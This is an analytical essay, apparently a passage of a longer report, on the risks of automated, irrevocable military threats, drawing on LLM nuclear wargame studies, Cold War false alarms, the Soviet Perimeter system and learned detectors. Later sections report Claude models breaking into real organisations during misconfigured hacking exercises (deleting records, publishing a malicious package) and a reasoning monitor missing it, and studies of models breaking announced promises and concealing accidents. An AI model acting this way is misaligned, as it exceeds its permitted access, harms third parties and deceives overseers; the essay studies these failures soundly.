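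Rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's actions went wrong, for example, GPT-5.2 described Claude as having "a consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances.

However, assuming the worst was often reasonable. Claude went beyond its signals in 70% of its middle-level actions. Even if accidents accounted for 15% of all these actions, nearly four in five of those that went beyond its signals would have been deliberate. GPT-5.2 went beyond its signals in only about 10% of its actions, so an accident was a much more plausible explanation when it did. Payne quotes examples of the misreadings but doesn't report how often they occurred, so it is unclear whether the models took this difference into account.

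The simulation also encouraged the hostile reading. It reminded each model of its rival's most dramatic departures from its signals under a heading that labeled them significant past deceptions, so a large enough accident would also have been listed as a deception.

People did better in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, where most players did not retaliate after a first defection when they knew that moves sometimes went wrong. But players lost little by being patient in that game, whereas in the simulated nuclear crises patience usually meant losing territory.

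Admitting an accident might not have helped much, because a model that had escalated on purpose would have had the same reason to call it an accident. A rival that knew Claude's record could reasonably have ignored the excuse. An admission would have been more convincing if the model had also de-escalated on the next turn, giving up whatever it had gained from the accident.

### What the threats achieved

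When a model took a nuclear-level action and its opponent had another turn, the opponent de-escalated in 25% of 268 cases. For tactical nuclear strikes and more severe actions, Payne's two counts put the rate at 14% and 18%. Opponents de-escalated on the turn after 27% of the models' 285 explicit conditional threats.

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, based on a count that treats a threat as a failure whenever the opponent carries on as before. Under this rule, a threat can count as a failure even if it worked. For example, Claude once threatened an overwhelming response to any nuclear launch against its territory. Such a threat succeeds if no launch happens, but it would count as a failure if the opponent continued its conventional attack. The figures are better evidence that threats rarely made opponents retreat, which is usually harder than stopping them from going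 further.

The models never made a concession in about 650 decisions, although eight of the 30 options involved giving something up. The most accommodating option they chose was returning to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. The models had reasons not to concede, since the less aggressive side usually lost territory and some scenarios included warnings that backing down would invite further challenges. But these reasons don't fully explain the pattern, because the smallest concession, a symbolic gesture that scored −5, would have led them to lose hardly more territory than returning to pre-crisis positions.

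Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. The evidence is three games in which a model played itself.

| Model playing itself | Credibility on both sides | First nuclear-level move | Length of game | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns | Rising power challenges a declining one |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns | Test of an alliance |
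| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns | Race for minerals, with a deadline |

Of the two high-credibility games, Claude's ended quickly in a knockout, while in GPT-5.2's neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The low-credibility game was almost as short as Claude's. Each pairing played only one game, and each game used a different scenario, so the results are very weak evidence about the effect of credibility.

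The word also means something different here. A model earned a high rating by doing what it said it would do, including keeping promises of restraint. GPT-5.2 was reliably restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost all four such games against other models.

GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline, partly because its rivals had stopped taking its warnings seriously. In one game it signalled a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. On the next turn it signalled a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and carried it out. Gemini had forecast a conventional mobilisation, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through. A target could likewise mistake a binding threat for a bluff, especially if the threatener had bluffed before binding itself.

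### Accidents that could only escalate

The main problem with the study is that its accidents could only make actions more aggressive, whereas in a real crisis an order to attack may also fail to get through. Accidents were frequent too, at roughly one for every six nuclear-level actions.

Three games ended in full nuclear war, but only Gemini chose that outcome, in one game. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of the other games and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into full nuclear war. Payne points this out but still counts both wars in GPT-5.2's totals and describes the model as willing to escalate that far. The accidents ended both games, so GPT-5.2 could not explain them and Gemini could not respond.

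Counting by game rather than by decision also makes nuclear use look more common than it was. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for threats of nuclear strikes. The average game involved about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 2% chance of leading to nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include it. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, note that such experiments have produced alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI.

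*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes another game between two nuclear-armed AI players and argues that the cause of such escalation is still unknown and could be the models, the rules or the wording of the scenarios. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that wargames with language models should not inform policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit, and that for now they should be used to expose failures in the models.

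By that standard, the models' failure to disclose accidents is still a useful result. The accident rule inflated the number of nuclear wars, but it didn't prevent the models from disclosing accidents, and they never did so in around 40 opportunities. The misreadings are also still valid as examples, though not as a measure of how often models misread each other. Accidents that made an action milder might also have caused misreadings, since Claude interpreted GPT-5.2's repeated failures to follow through as bluffing.

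### Attacking before there is anything to misread

Fear of the other side can start a war even without an accident. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play 320 games in which each agent could attack or wait, and the first attack ended the game. An agent did best if it attacked a rival that waited, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if it waited and was attacked.

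| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| Same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents, unknown number of periods | 81% |
| Two agents, told there are exactly ten periods | 100% |

In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, before either agent had seen the other do anything. GPT-5 explained one such attack by writing that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". In 25 of the 52 wars, the attacker's rival had chosen to wait.

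This is weaker evidence of misperception than it seems. In any single period, an agent does better by attacking whatever its rival does, so it might attack a rival it correctly expected to wait. Only the prospect of further peaceful periods gives it a reason to hold back. The models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Sonnet started no wars in the basic version, while GPT-5 fought in 96% of its games across all four versions.

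Surprisingly, nearly all of the reduction in war from messages came in the first period, before agents could read any. Simply expecting to communicate seems to have made the agents more willing to wait. The messages were not binding, so agents may not need irrevocable commitments to feel safer about holding back. But the game had no accidents, so it can't show whether messages would have stopped a war that started by mistake.

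### Different answers to the same question

A rival also has trouble predicting a model that behaves differently each time it faces the same situation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, asking each question five times with the options in random order. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers to the questions about escalation recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

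All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Many of Payne's 21 games might therefore have gone differently if the same models had played them again.

Inconsistency between answers would matter even more if a language model had to judge whether a trigger had been met. Suppose a model wrongly calls an ambiguous report an attack one time in five. An agent that acted on a single answer would have a 20% chance of a false trigger. If it asked five times and acted only when at least three answers said "attack", the chance would fall to about 6%. Asking again would not remove a mistake that the model made every time, just as consulting several allies would not correct an error in a satellite feed they all relied on.

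A model that answers consistently isn't necessarily restrained. Gemini gave the most consistent answers to the escalation questions but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

The models' advice also depended on the country they advised. In otherwise identical scenarios, they recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. An American official who tested a model only by asking what the United States should do could therefore badly underestimate how often it would recommend nuclear options when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of these differences may be strategically appropriate, since nuclear states have different doctrines.

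A model's answers to single questions are a poor guide to how it will behave in a long crisis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4 reached at least the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 86% of its games in Payne's study. The difference between the models may explain part of this gap, but a game also gives a model many turns to escalate, against a rival that may be escalating too.

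### Announcements that do not bind

There is strong evidence that a model's announcements are not as good as binding, so having a model state a threat may not make it credible. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues tested models in six simple games with known payoffs, such as one in which diners split a bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. The share of announcements that models broke ranged from 29% for a small Qwen model to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

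The prompt told each model what it had announced, rather than letting it choose, and then asked what it would actually do. Many of the departures were also harmless. When a model could gain without hurting the group, it did so 73% of the time, compared with 38% when the group would lose. In most cases the model did not acknowledge in its written reasoning that it was breaking a promise.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let the models write their own announcements and play ten rounds in groups of five. The announcements were still unreliable. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of them in the restaurant game but 15% in a game where the group's reward depended on its least hard-working member. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in that game but 62% in one where somebody had to volunteer to take a loss. Where models broke their word most often, they had usually planned to before making the announcement.

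The prompts instructed the models to maximise their own outcome and made clear that the final choice was separate from the announcement. The results therefore don't show how often a model would break its word if instructed to keep it. They do suggest a problem for threats of mutual harm. Carrying out such a threat leaves the model itself worse off, so a model that abandons its announcements whenever it would gain by doing so would abandon the threat too. In Payne's games, however, Claude often did more than it had announced, so a rival can't safely assume that a model's threats are exaggerated.

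Models also differed in how they treated each other's announcements. In the restaurant game, Llama-4-Maverick tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would, while GPT-5.2 and Claude ordered the expensive one regardless. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Playing for ten rounds did not close the gap. If an agent bound to a threat met a model that ignored announcements, the threat would fail to deter and the agent would have to carry it out. Proof that the agent was bound might help, but only if the other model treated that proof differently from an ordinary announcement.

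In the first round of the restaurant game, GPT-5.2 and Claude both usually announced that they would order the cheap dish, then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive dish. This honesty left the models no better off, because everyone was still ordering the expensive dish.

### Varying only whether a threat can be cancelled

The models in Payne's games misread accidents, but they could change course on every turn, so the study does not show what irrevocable commitment adds to the danger.

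To test this, a researcher could write a single threat for the defending model, for example that it will strike a base if the other side fires on its forces. A detector with known error rates would report whether an attack had occurred. In half of the games, the software would carry out the threat as soon as the detector reported an attack. In the other half, it would first prompt the defending model to confirm or cancel the strike. The games would otherwise be identical, with the same payoffs, wording and sequence of detector errors. Play would continue after a strike so that the researcher could see whether the target retaliated.

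The experiment should separately vary whether the target believes the defender can cancel the strike. Within each half, the software would tell some targets that the defender could cancel and others that it couldn't, regardless of the truth. Comparing how often the two groups attacked would measure how much irrevocability adds to the threat's credibility. Comparing how often false triggers ended in a strike, with and without the power to cancel, would measure how much irrevocability adds to the risk of a mistaken strike. The defender's decisions would also provide values for *v* and *w* in the earlier override example, the shares of genuine and false executions that the defender cancels.

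The researcher would need about 290 games for each belief, or 580 in total, to have a good chance of detecting a fall in attacks from 30% of games to 20%. That is far more than Payne's 21 but less than twice as many as Chupilkin ran. If one game in ten had a false trigger, that would be about 58 games, and the defending model could cancel the strike in about half of them. Repeating the experiment with a more reliable detector would then show how rare false triggers must be before irrevocability does these models more good than harm. The models might still identify the crisis as a test, and the threat of a strike might then deter them less than it would in a real crisis.

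## Case records: nuclear false alarms and automatic retaliation

Between 1979 and 1995, American, Soviet and Russian warning systems reported several missile attacks that were not happening. Nobody launched missiles in response, and people still argue about how much of that was luck. It is easier to work out what an irrevocably committed system would have done, because its response depends only on its trigger and its inputs. The trigger could be an attack appearing on a command post's screens, detection of an attack by both satellites and radars, or nuclear explosions on the system's own country's territory.

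### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Someone had accidentally fed a test scenario into the live warning system, which automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, noticed that the satellites and radars showed no attack. In his report on the incident to President Carter, forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that they ruled out an attack in less than six minutes. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, but no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

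The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, gives a more alarming account. It reports that NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. This is hard to reconcile with Brown's account, and he had a reason to reassure the president about a system he was responsible for.

Even if Brown's account is right, an agent committed to retaliating whenever the screens showed an attack would have struck immediately. Programming it to ignore implausible attacks would not have helped, because the scenario simulated a plausible, full-scale attack. An agent that also needed satellites and radars to detect the missiles would not have struck.

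### A faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent a test message to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a faulty chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

*False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes three incidents. On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. On 3 June it showed two missiles and then 200, and in less than two minutes the command had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. On 6 June it showed 2,000 missiles, and the crews started their engines again. The false data arose only in the messages NORAD sent out and never appeared on NORAD's own screens.

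US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that all the command posts dismissed the 3 June data within minutes. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the data showed different attacks at different command posts. Yet the alarm took over half an hour to end. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a conference of senior officers to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standard procedure, that call prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off.

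*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that the second engine start is harder to excuse, because by then the officers knew the system was producing errors. NORAD was even running the same equipment to try to reproduce the fault. But Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of attack. The command later told him to compare NORAD's data with the sensors first in most circumstances. People following a rigid rule behaved much as a bound agent would have. The mistake did little harm because the crews could switch their engines off.

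Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, concluded that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both claims could be true, since Soviet leaders might have reacted to American bombers preparing to take off.

Hart and Goldwater also worried that officers might dismiss a real warning because an attacker had first fed false data into the system. An agent committed to retaliating whenever the screens showed an attack would not dismiss the real warning, but anyone who could insert false data could also make it start a war. The senators recommended separating the job of deciding whether an attack is under way from the job of responding to it, while automatic retaliation combines the two.

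### Sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had to judge whether the warning was genuine. The satellites were supposed to give Soviet leaders up to 30 minutes to react, compared with about 15 from radar alone.

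*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds caused the alarm. The satellite, the missile fields in Montana and the sun had lined up, so the clouds could reflect sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The designers had chosen a low viewing angle to keep out background light, but near the equinox that angle let in far more of it.

Petrov thought the chance of a real attack was about even, but he reported a false alarm because no radar had confirmed the launches and he didn't believe anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Chatham House, in a study of three nuclear crises, adds that readings from other satellites matched the first warning and that the computer gave it the highest reliability rating. The matching readings are odd if the sun's alignment affected only one satellite. If the account is right, an agent that only checked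 one satellite against another would have struck, but a requirement for radar confirmation would have prevented the strike.

Chatham House thinks Petrov's alarm could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a procedure that makes this much less likely. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If commanders had accepted the alarm as genuine, Soviet leaders could have issued a preliminary command, which would have connected the launch system without firing anything. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig's account seems more convincing because it explains what would have happened after Petrov's decision, though much of the evidence comes from memoirs and interviews.

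### VRYAN and the war scare

Petrov's alarm came when Soviet leaders were already worried about a surprise attack. In 1981 the KGB began an intelligence programme to look for signs that the United States was preparing such an attack. It was called RYaN or VRYAN, from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. Chatham House describes the programme's reports as often inflated and inaccurate, and says they increased the demand for more. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that officers abroad did not believe the alarming reports they sent to Moscow, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them.

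The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet power with American power. According to a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model combined about 40,000 weighted items and scored Soviet power on a scale that set American power at 100. Its operators considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at a score of 60 or above, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. An agent bound to attack when the score fell below 50 would have started a war, although the United States was not planning a first strike. Officers would have had no obvious error to notice, unlike in the case of a faulty chip, because the score declined gradually.

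In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness. A US intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, but the 1990 review judged that the estimate had played down a real fear. Historians still disagree. Some read the declassified documents as showing that the Kremlin feared war, while Simon Miles, drawing on Eastern bloc archives, argued in 2020 that the war scare was largely a myth. Petrov's alarm was more dangerous if Soviet leaders were frightened, because they would have been more likely to believe it. A bound agent would have responded the same way regardless of its leaders' fear.

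### Rockets that were really there

Sensors can also correctly detect a missile but misjudge where it is going. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands during training. Odom (1980) told the national security adviser in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Requiring two independent sensors to agree would not necessarily have prevented a false trigger, because both might have confirmed the launch.

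On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights, and Russia's warning system classified it as a possible attack. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators. The alarm ended when tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* reports that the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase and lasted about eight minutes, ending perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision. Podvig doubts that the alert reached the briefcase. In Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), a collection of conflicting accounts, he finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day, and he rates the danger at about three out of ten.

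The Russian military had considered that one missile exploding at high altitude might blind its radars before a larger attack. A cautious designer might therefore have let a single missile trigger automatic retaliation, even though, by Petrov's reasoning, a single rocket could not be the start of a nuclear war.

### What each trigger would have done

The table shows how an agent with each kind of trigger would have responded, assuming that nobody could intervene.

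| Alarm | Trigger: warning on a command post's screen | Trigger: satellites and radars both detect an attack | Trigger: nuclear explosions at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979, test scenario | Strikes | Holds | Holds |
| March 1980, Soviet training launches | Strikes if a possible impact counts | Might strike | Holds |
| May and June 1980, faulty chip | Strikes | Holds | Holds |
| September 1983, sunlight | Strikes if five missiles are enough | Holds | Holds |
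| January 1995, research rocket | Strikes if one missile is enough | Might strike | Holds |

An agent's response would also depend on its data source and on how long a warning had to last before it acted. An agent connected to NORAD's own screens would have missed the 1980 errors but acted on the 1979 scenario. One that acted only on warnings that lasted a minute would have ignored the six-second alarm on 28 May.

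None of the alarms would have triggered an agent that waited for nuclear explosions. Such an agent cannot launch before the attack arrives, so its weapons and communications have to survive it. The Soviet Union accepted this limitation. Podvig cites a document in which Soviet planners expected only about 15% of mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

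### How often alarms happened

Hart and Goldwater give the best figures. They counted the conference calls that American command posts held between January 1979 and June 1980 to assess possible threats.

| Reason for the call | Number | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Routine detection or change to a sensor | 3,703 | 7 a day |
| Detection that might threaten North America | 147 | 2 a week |
| Threat serious enough to involve senior officers | 4 | 1 every 4.5 months |
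| Attack requiring the president's decision | 0 | None |

None of the four serious calls concerned a real attack. Three were the alarms of November, March and 3 June. The fourth came in October 1979, when a radar in Oregon registered a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. An agent that struck after every such call would have done so about 2.7 times a year. In the power-grid example, commitment stopped being worthwhile at a false-trigger rate of 0.9% a year, about 300 times lower.

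These are counts of calls, so they leave out errors that nobody thought worth a call. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data from computer or communications faults, and its spokesmen could only say that such errors might happen two or three times a year.

The false-trigger rate of a more careful agent is much harder to estimate. Even if no false alarm in those 18 months would have met a trigger requiring warnings from both satellites and radars, the true rate could still be as high as two a year at the 95% confidence level. Longer records would help, but Podvig describes the Soviet record as fragmentary, with almost no documentary evidence of accidents. He is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

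The famous cases are also a selected group. People remember frightening alarms, and retelling can make them more frightening, as may have happened with the Norwegian rocket. On the other hand, an alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. An earlier Chatham House review concluded that the world had been lucky. The peaceful outcomes alone can't establish whether that is right, because five alarms that each had a one-in-ten chance of causing a war would still have had a 59% chance of all ending peacefully.

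### How Perimeter worked

Nuclear explosions were part of what triggered the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) pieced together how the system worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and run it, and American officials confirmed key details.

1. In a crisis, the General Staff would send a message to a radio bunker outside Moscow. The message contained part of the codes needed to unlock the missiles and allowed the bunker to act on its own.
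2. Equipment at the bunker would check whether it had lost contact with the General Staff and whether nuclear weapons had exploded nearby.
3. If both conditions held, it would assemble a launch order and send it by a buried antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. Those rockets would take off and, during a flight of about 30 minutes, broadcast the order to nuclear missiles across the country.
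5. The missiles would launch without any action by their local crews.

In November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair identifies the first as a command rocket that relayed a launch order to the second.

Accounts differ on what people had to do in the Perimeter system. Blair describes a small team in the bunker carrying out mechanical procedures while everything else was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz say the system would transfer launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker. Podvig says the degree of autonomy is unknown, but he cites Soviet documents showing that a fully automatic mode lacked support among the leadership and never went into operation. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch, so on that evidence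 Perimeter was not an irrevocable commitment.

There were good reasons to leave the decision to a person. The designers of the Soviet command system wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact. Podvig also reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have considered it an accident. A fully automatic system might have retaliated if the explosion had also cut its link to the General Staff. RAND, a US research organisation, lists a false attack indication by the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to inadvertent nuclear war.

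Keeping Perimeter secret seems strange, because a secret system can't deter anyone. One Soviet proposal in the 1980s was to activate the automatic mode in a crisis and notify the adversary, but that mode never won enough support. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which two Soviet insiders give another explanation. They say Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, who would be less tempted to launch on an uncertain warning if they knew that retaliation was guaranteed even after their deaths. It could do this without the enemy knowing it existed. A partly automatic system could therefore make a war by mistake less likely, if leaders trusted it enough to wait.

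The United States dealt with the same danger by giving some military commanders authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. According to Blair, these arrangements lasted from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s. A person still had to judge whether the conditions were met, but more people had the power to start a nuclear war.

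### Proposals for an American dead hand

In a 2019 article, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response system of its own. They worried that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give an order. They suggested a system based on artificial intelligence that would carry out responses chosen in advance.

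Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said soon afterwards that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would hesitate to use AI. Nobody has data from a real missile attack on the United States, so designers would have to train the system largely on simulations. The 1979 alarm came from a simulation, and a system trained on similar ones might have classified it as a perfect example of an attack.

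Short warning is a real problem, but automation is only one solution. A country whose weapons can survive an attack can wait instead. Soviet planners chose to wait, although they had even less warning than the Americans.

### Official policy on human control

Governments with nuclear weapons have mostly moved towards promising human control. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human involved in all actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements with no means of verification, and later governments can abandon them.

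Russian policy leaves more room for a fast response. Its published 2020 doctrine allowed Russia to use nuclear weapons if it received reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against itself or its allies. In 2024, Russia extended this to massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks Russia may have chosen the wording to keep attackers uncertain, and he expects its actual procedures to resemble the Soviet ones.

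Keeping a person in charge of the launch also does little to improve the warnings that person receives. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* argues that officers in 1980 gave too much weight to a screen of random numbers even though they could see that the sensors had detected nothing. If an AI system produced the warning on that screen, calling NORAD might not help, because NORAD might not know how the system had reached its assessment.

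## Measurements and incidents: learned detectors and automated agents in use

A radar or an infrared sensor measures a physical quantity, so engineers can often work out what will fool it, as they did with the sunlight behind Petrov's alarm. No instrument measures "an intrusion" or "preparations for an attack", so an AI agent would probably detect triggers like these with a trained model, which applies patterns that it learned from examples and that nobody wrote down.

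No known model is used to judge whether the trigger for a binding threat has occurred. The closest evidence comes from models that filter chats, spot machine-written text or carry out hacking exercises, and from older automated systems that caused harm before anyone stopped them. None of these was carrying out a committed threat.

### Learning to recognise something that has never happened

A bank can train a fraud detector on thousands of confirmed frauds, but a government that wants to detect attacks on its power grid may have no real examples and so have to invent some. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, Claude's developer, also trained a filter to block requests for help with chemical and other weapons, using examples written by language models. In a test with 10,000 invented attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, the filter cut the success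 rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points.

The second figure is more trustworthy than the first because it comes from ordinary conversations, which are plentiful, while the first comes from made-up attacks. A government could likewise test its grid-defence agent on years of real traffic and still not know how often it would detect a real attack. Peacetime tests would also be a poor guide to the rate of false triggers in a crisis, when emergency repairs and reconnaissance by a nervous neighbouring country would change the traffic.

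Invented examples can also make a detector overconfident. Suppose developers train one on equal numbers of attacks and ordinary events, and it gives a new event a 99% chance of being an attack. That is correct if attacks are as common in use as they were in training. If only one event in 10,000 is an attack, the same evidence implies a chance of about 1%. Developers can correct the score if they know how common attacks are, but they can only guess the rate of an event that has never happened.

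### Mistaking the real internet for an exercise

In 2026 Anthropic discovered four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model was told to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, so it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

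Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed anything this serious. They had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. Designers of a trigger for war would face the same difficulty, since they can only test it on the confusing situations they think of.

Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic reran the model from points partway through the incident, editing what it had seen to test how much the evidence mattered. Stronger hints that the situation was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An agent that behaved this way could acknowledge that an alarm might be false and still retaliate.

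The model did better when it had no task to finish. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the history of the exercise, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system. This supports Hart and Goldwater's advice to separate assessing an attack from responding to it. A government could have one copy judge the evidence and another act on the verdict.

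### Evidence written by someone else

A trained detector often judges a party by reading text that the party itself may have written. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal what it had done, so the monitor failed without anyone trying to fool it. An attacker could write a misleading account on purpose, and a third country could plant evidence that an innocent neighbour had attacked.

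Anthropic warned of a related danger in 2025. Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report apparent wrongdoing if its instructions told it to act boldly, and the company said, in a passage that BGR quotes, that the model might do so in error if users gave it incomplete or misleading information. Someone could exploit this by giving the model misleading documents about a rival.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes incidents caused by planted inputs from those caused by misunderstood requests or by faults in the system, such as flawed training data. It recommends that companies keep activity logs and other records so that investigators can tell which of these caused an incident. If the agent has already carried out an irrevocable threat, the investigation will come too late to help the target.

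### Many detectors, one mistake

Copies of a model can make the same error, just as allies can when they rely on the same satellite feed. Opus 4.7, for example, attacked the same real company in four separate runs.

Different models can share errors too. Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors of machine-written text on 91 essays that people had written for an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays on average, largely because they treated simple, predictable wording as a sign of a machine. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have wrongly flagged the same essay in at most about 3% of cases, but they did so in 20%. Detectors have improved a great deal since then, but the result shows how plain writers, or states with unusual but innocent habits, could set off every detector at once.

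### From one check to a year of checks

An error rate that looks small on a test can be very high for a trigger, because the agent has to keep checking. If the grid-defence agent checks the control network once a minute, it makes 525,600 checks a year.

| False-positive rate per check | Expected false positives per year |
|---|---|
| 0.38%, as for the chat filter | About 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 53 |
| One in a million | 0.5 |
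| One in 58 million | 0.009 |

Only the rate in the last row is as low as the break-even rate in the power-grid example, which is about 0.9% a year. A much higher rate is acceptable for the chat filter because a user who is wrongly refused can rephrase the question.

The table somewhat exaggerates the problem, because errors tend to come in runs. A faulty relay might produce fifty false positives in an hour, but an agent that can strike only once would make only one false strike. Even so, an agent with an error rate of 0.01% would very likely strike by mistake within a year. Checking once an hour would cut errors by a factor of 60 but give an attacker up to an hour's start.

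The Claude incidents were also rare per run. In its first count, in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, across three incidents, or about one in 23,500 (quoted in Willison, 2026). At that rate, a million runs would include about 43 attacks on real systems.

### Programs that reacted to each other

On 6 May 2010 a large US fund used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the program aimed for 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. That rule works if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but high-speed trading programs were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The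 fund's program responded to the extra volume by selling faster.

The Dow Jones index fell to about 9% below the previous day's close, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour, after a brief automatic pause in futures trading. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, which was possible because a trade is an entry in a record. A government that blacks out a city by mistake can't undo the harm done before it restores the power.

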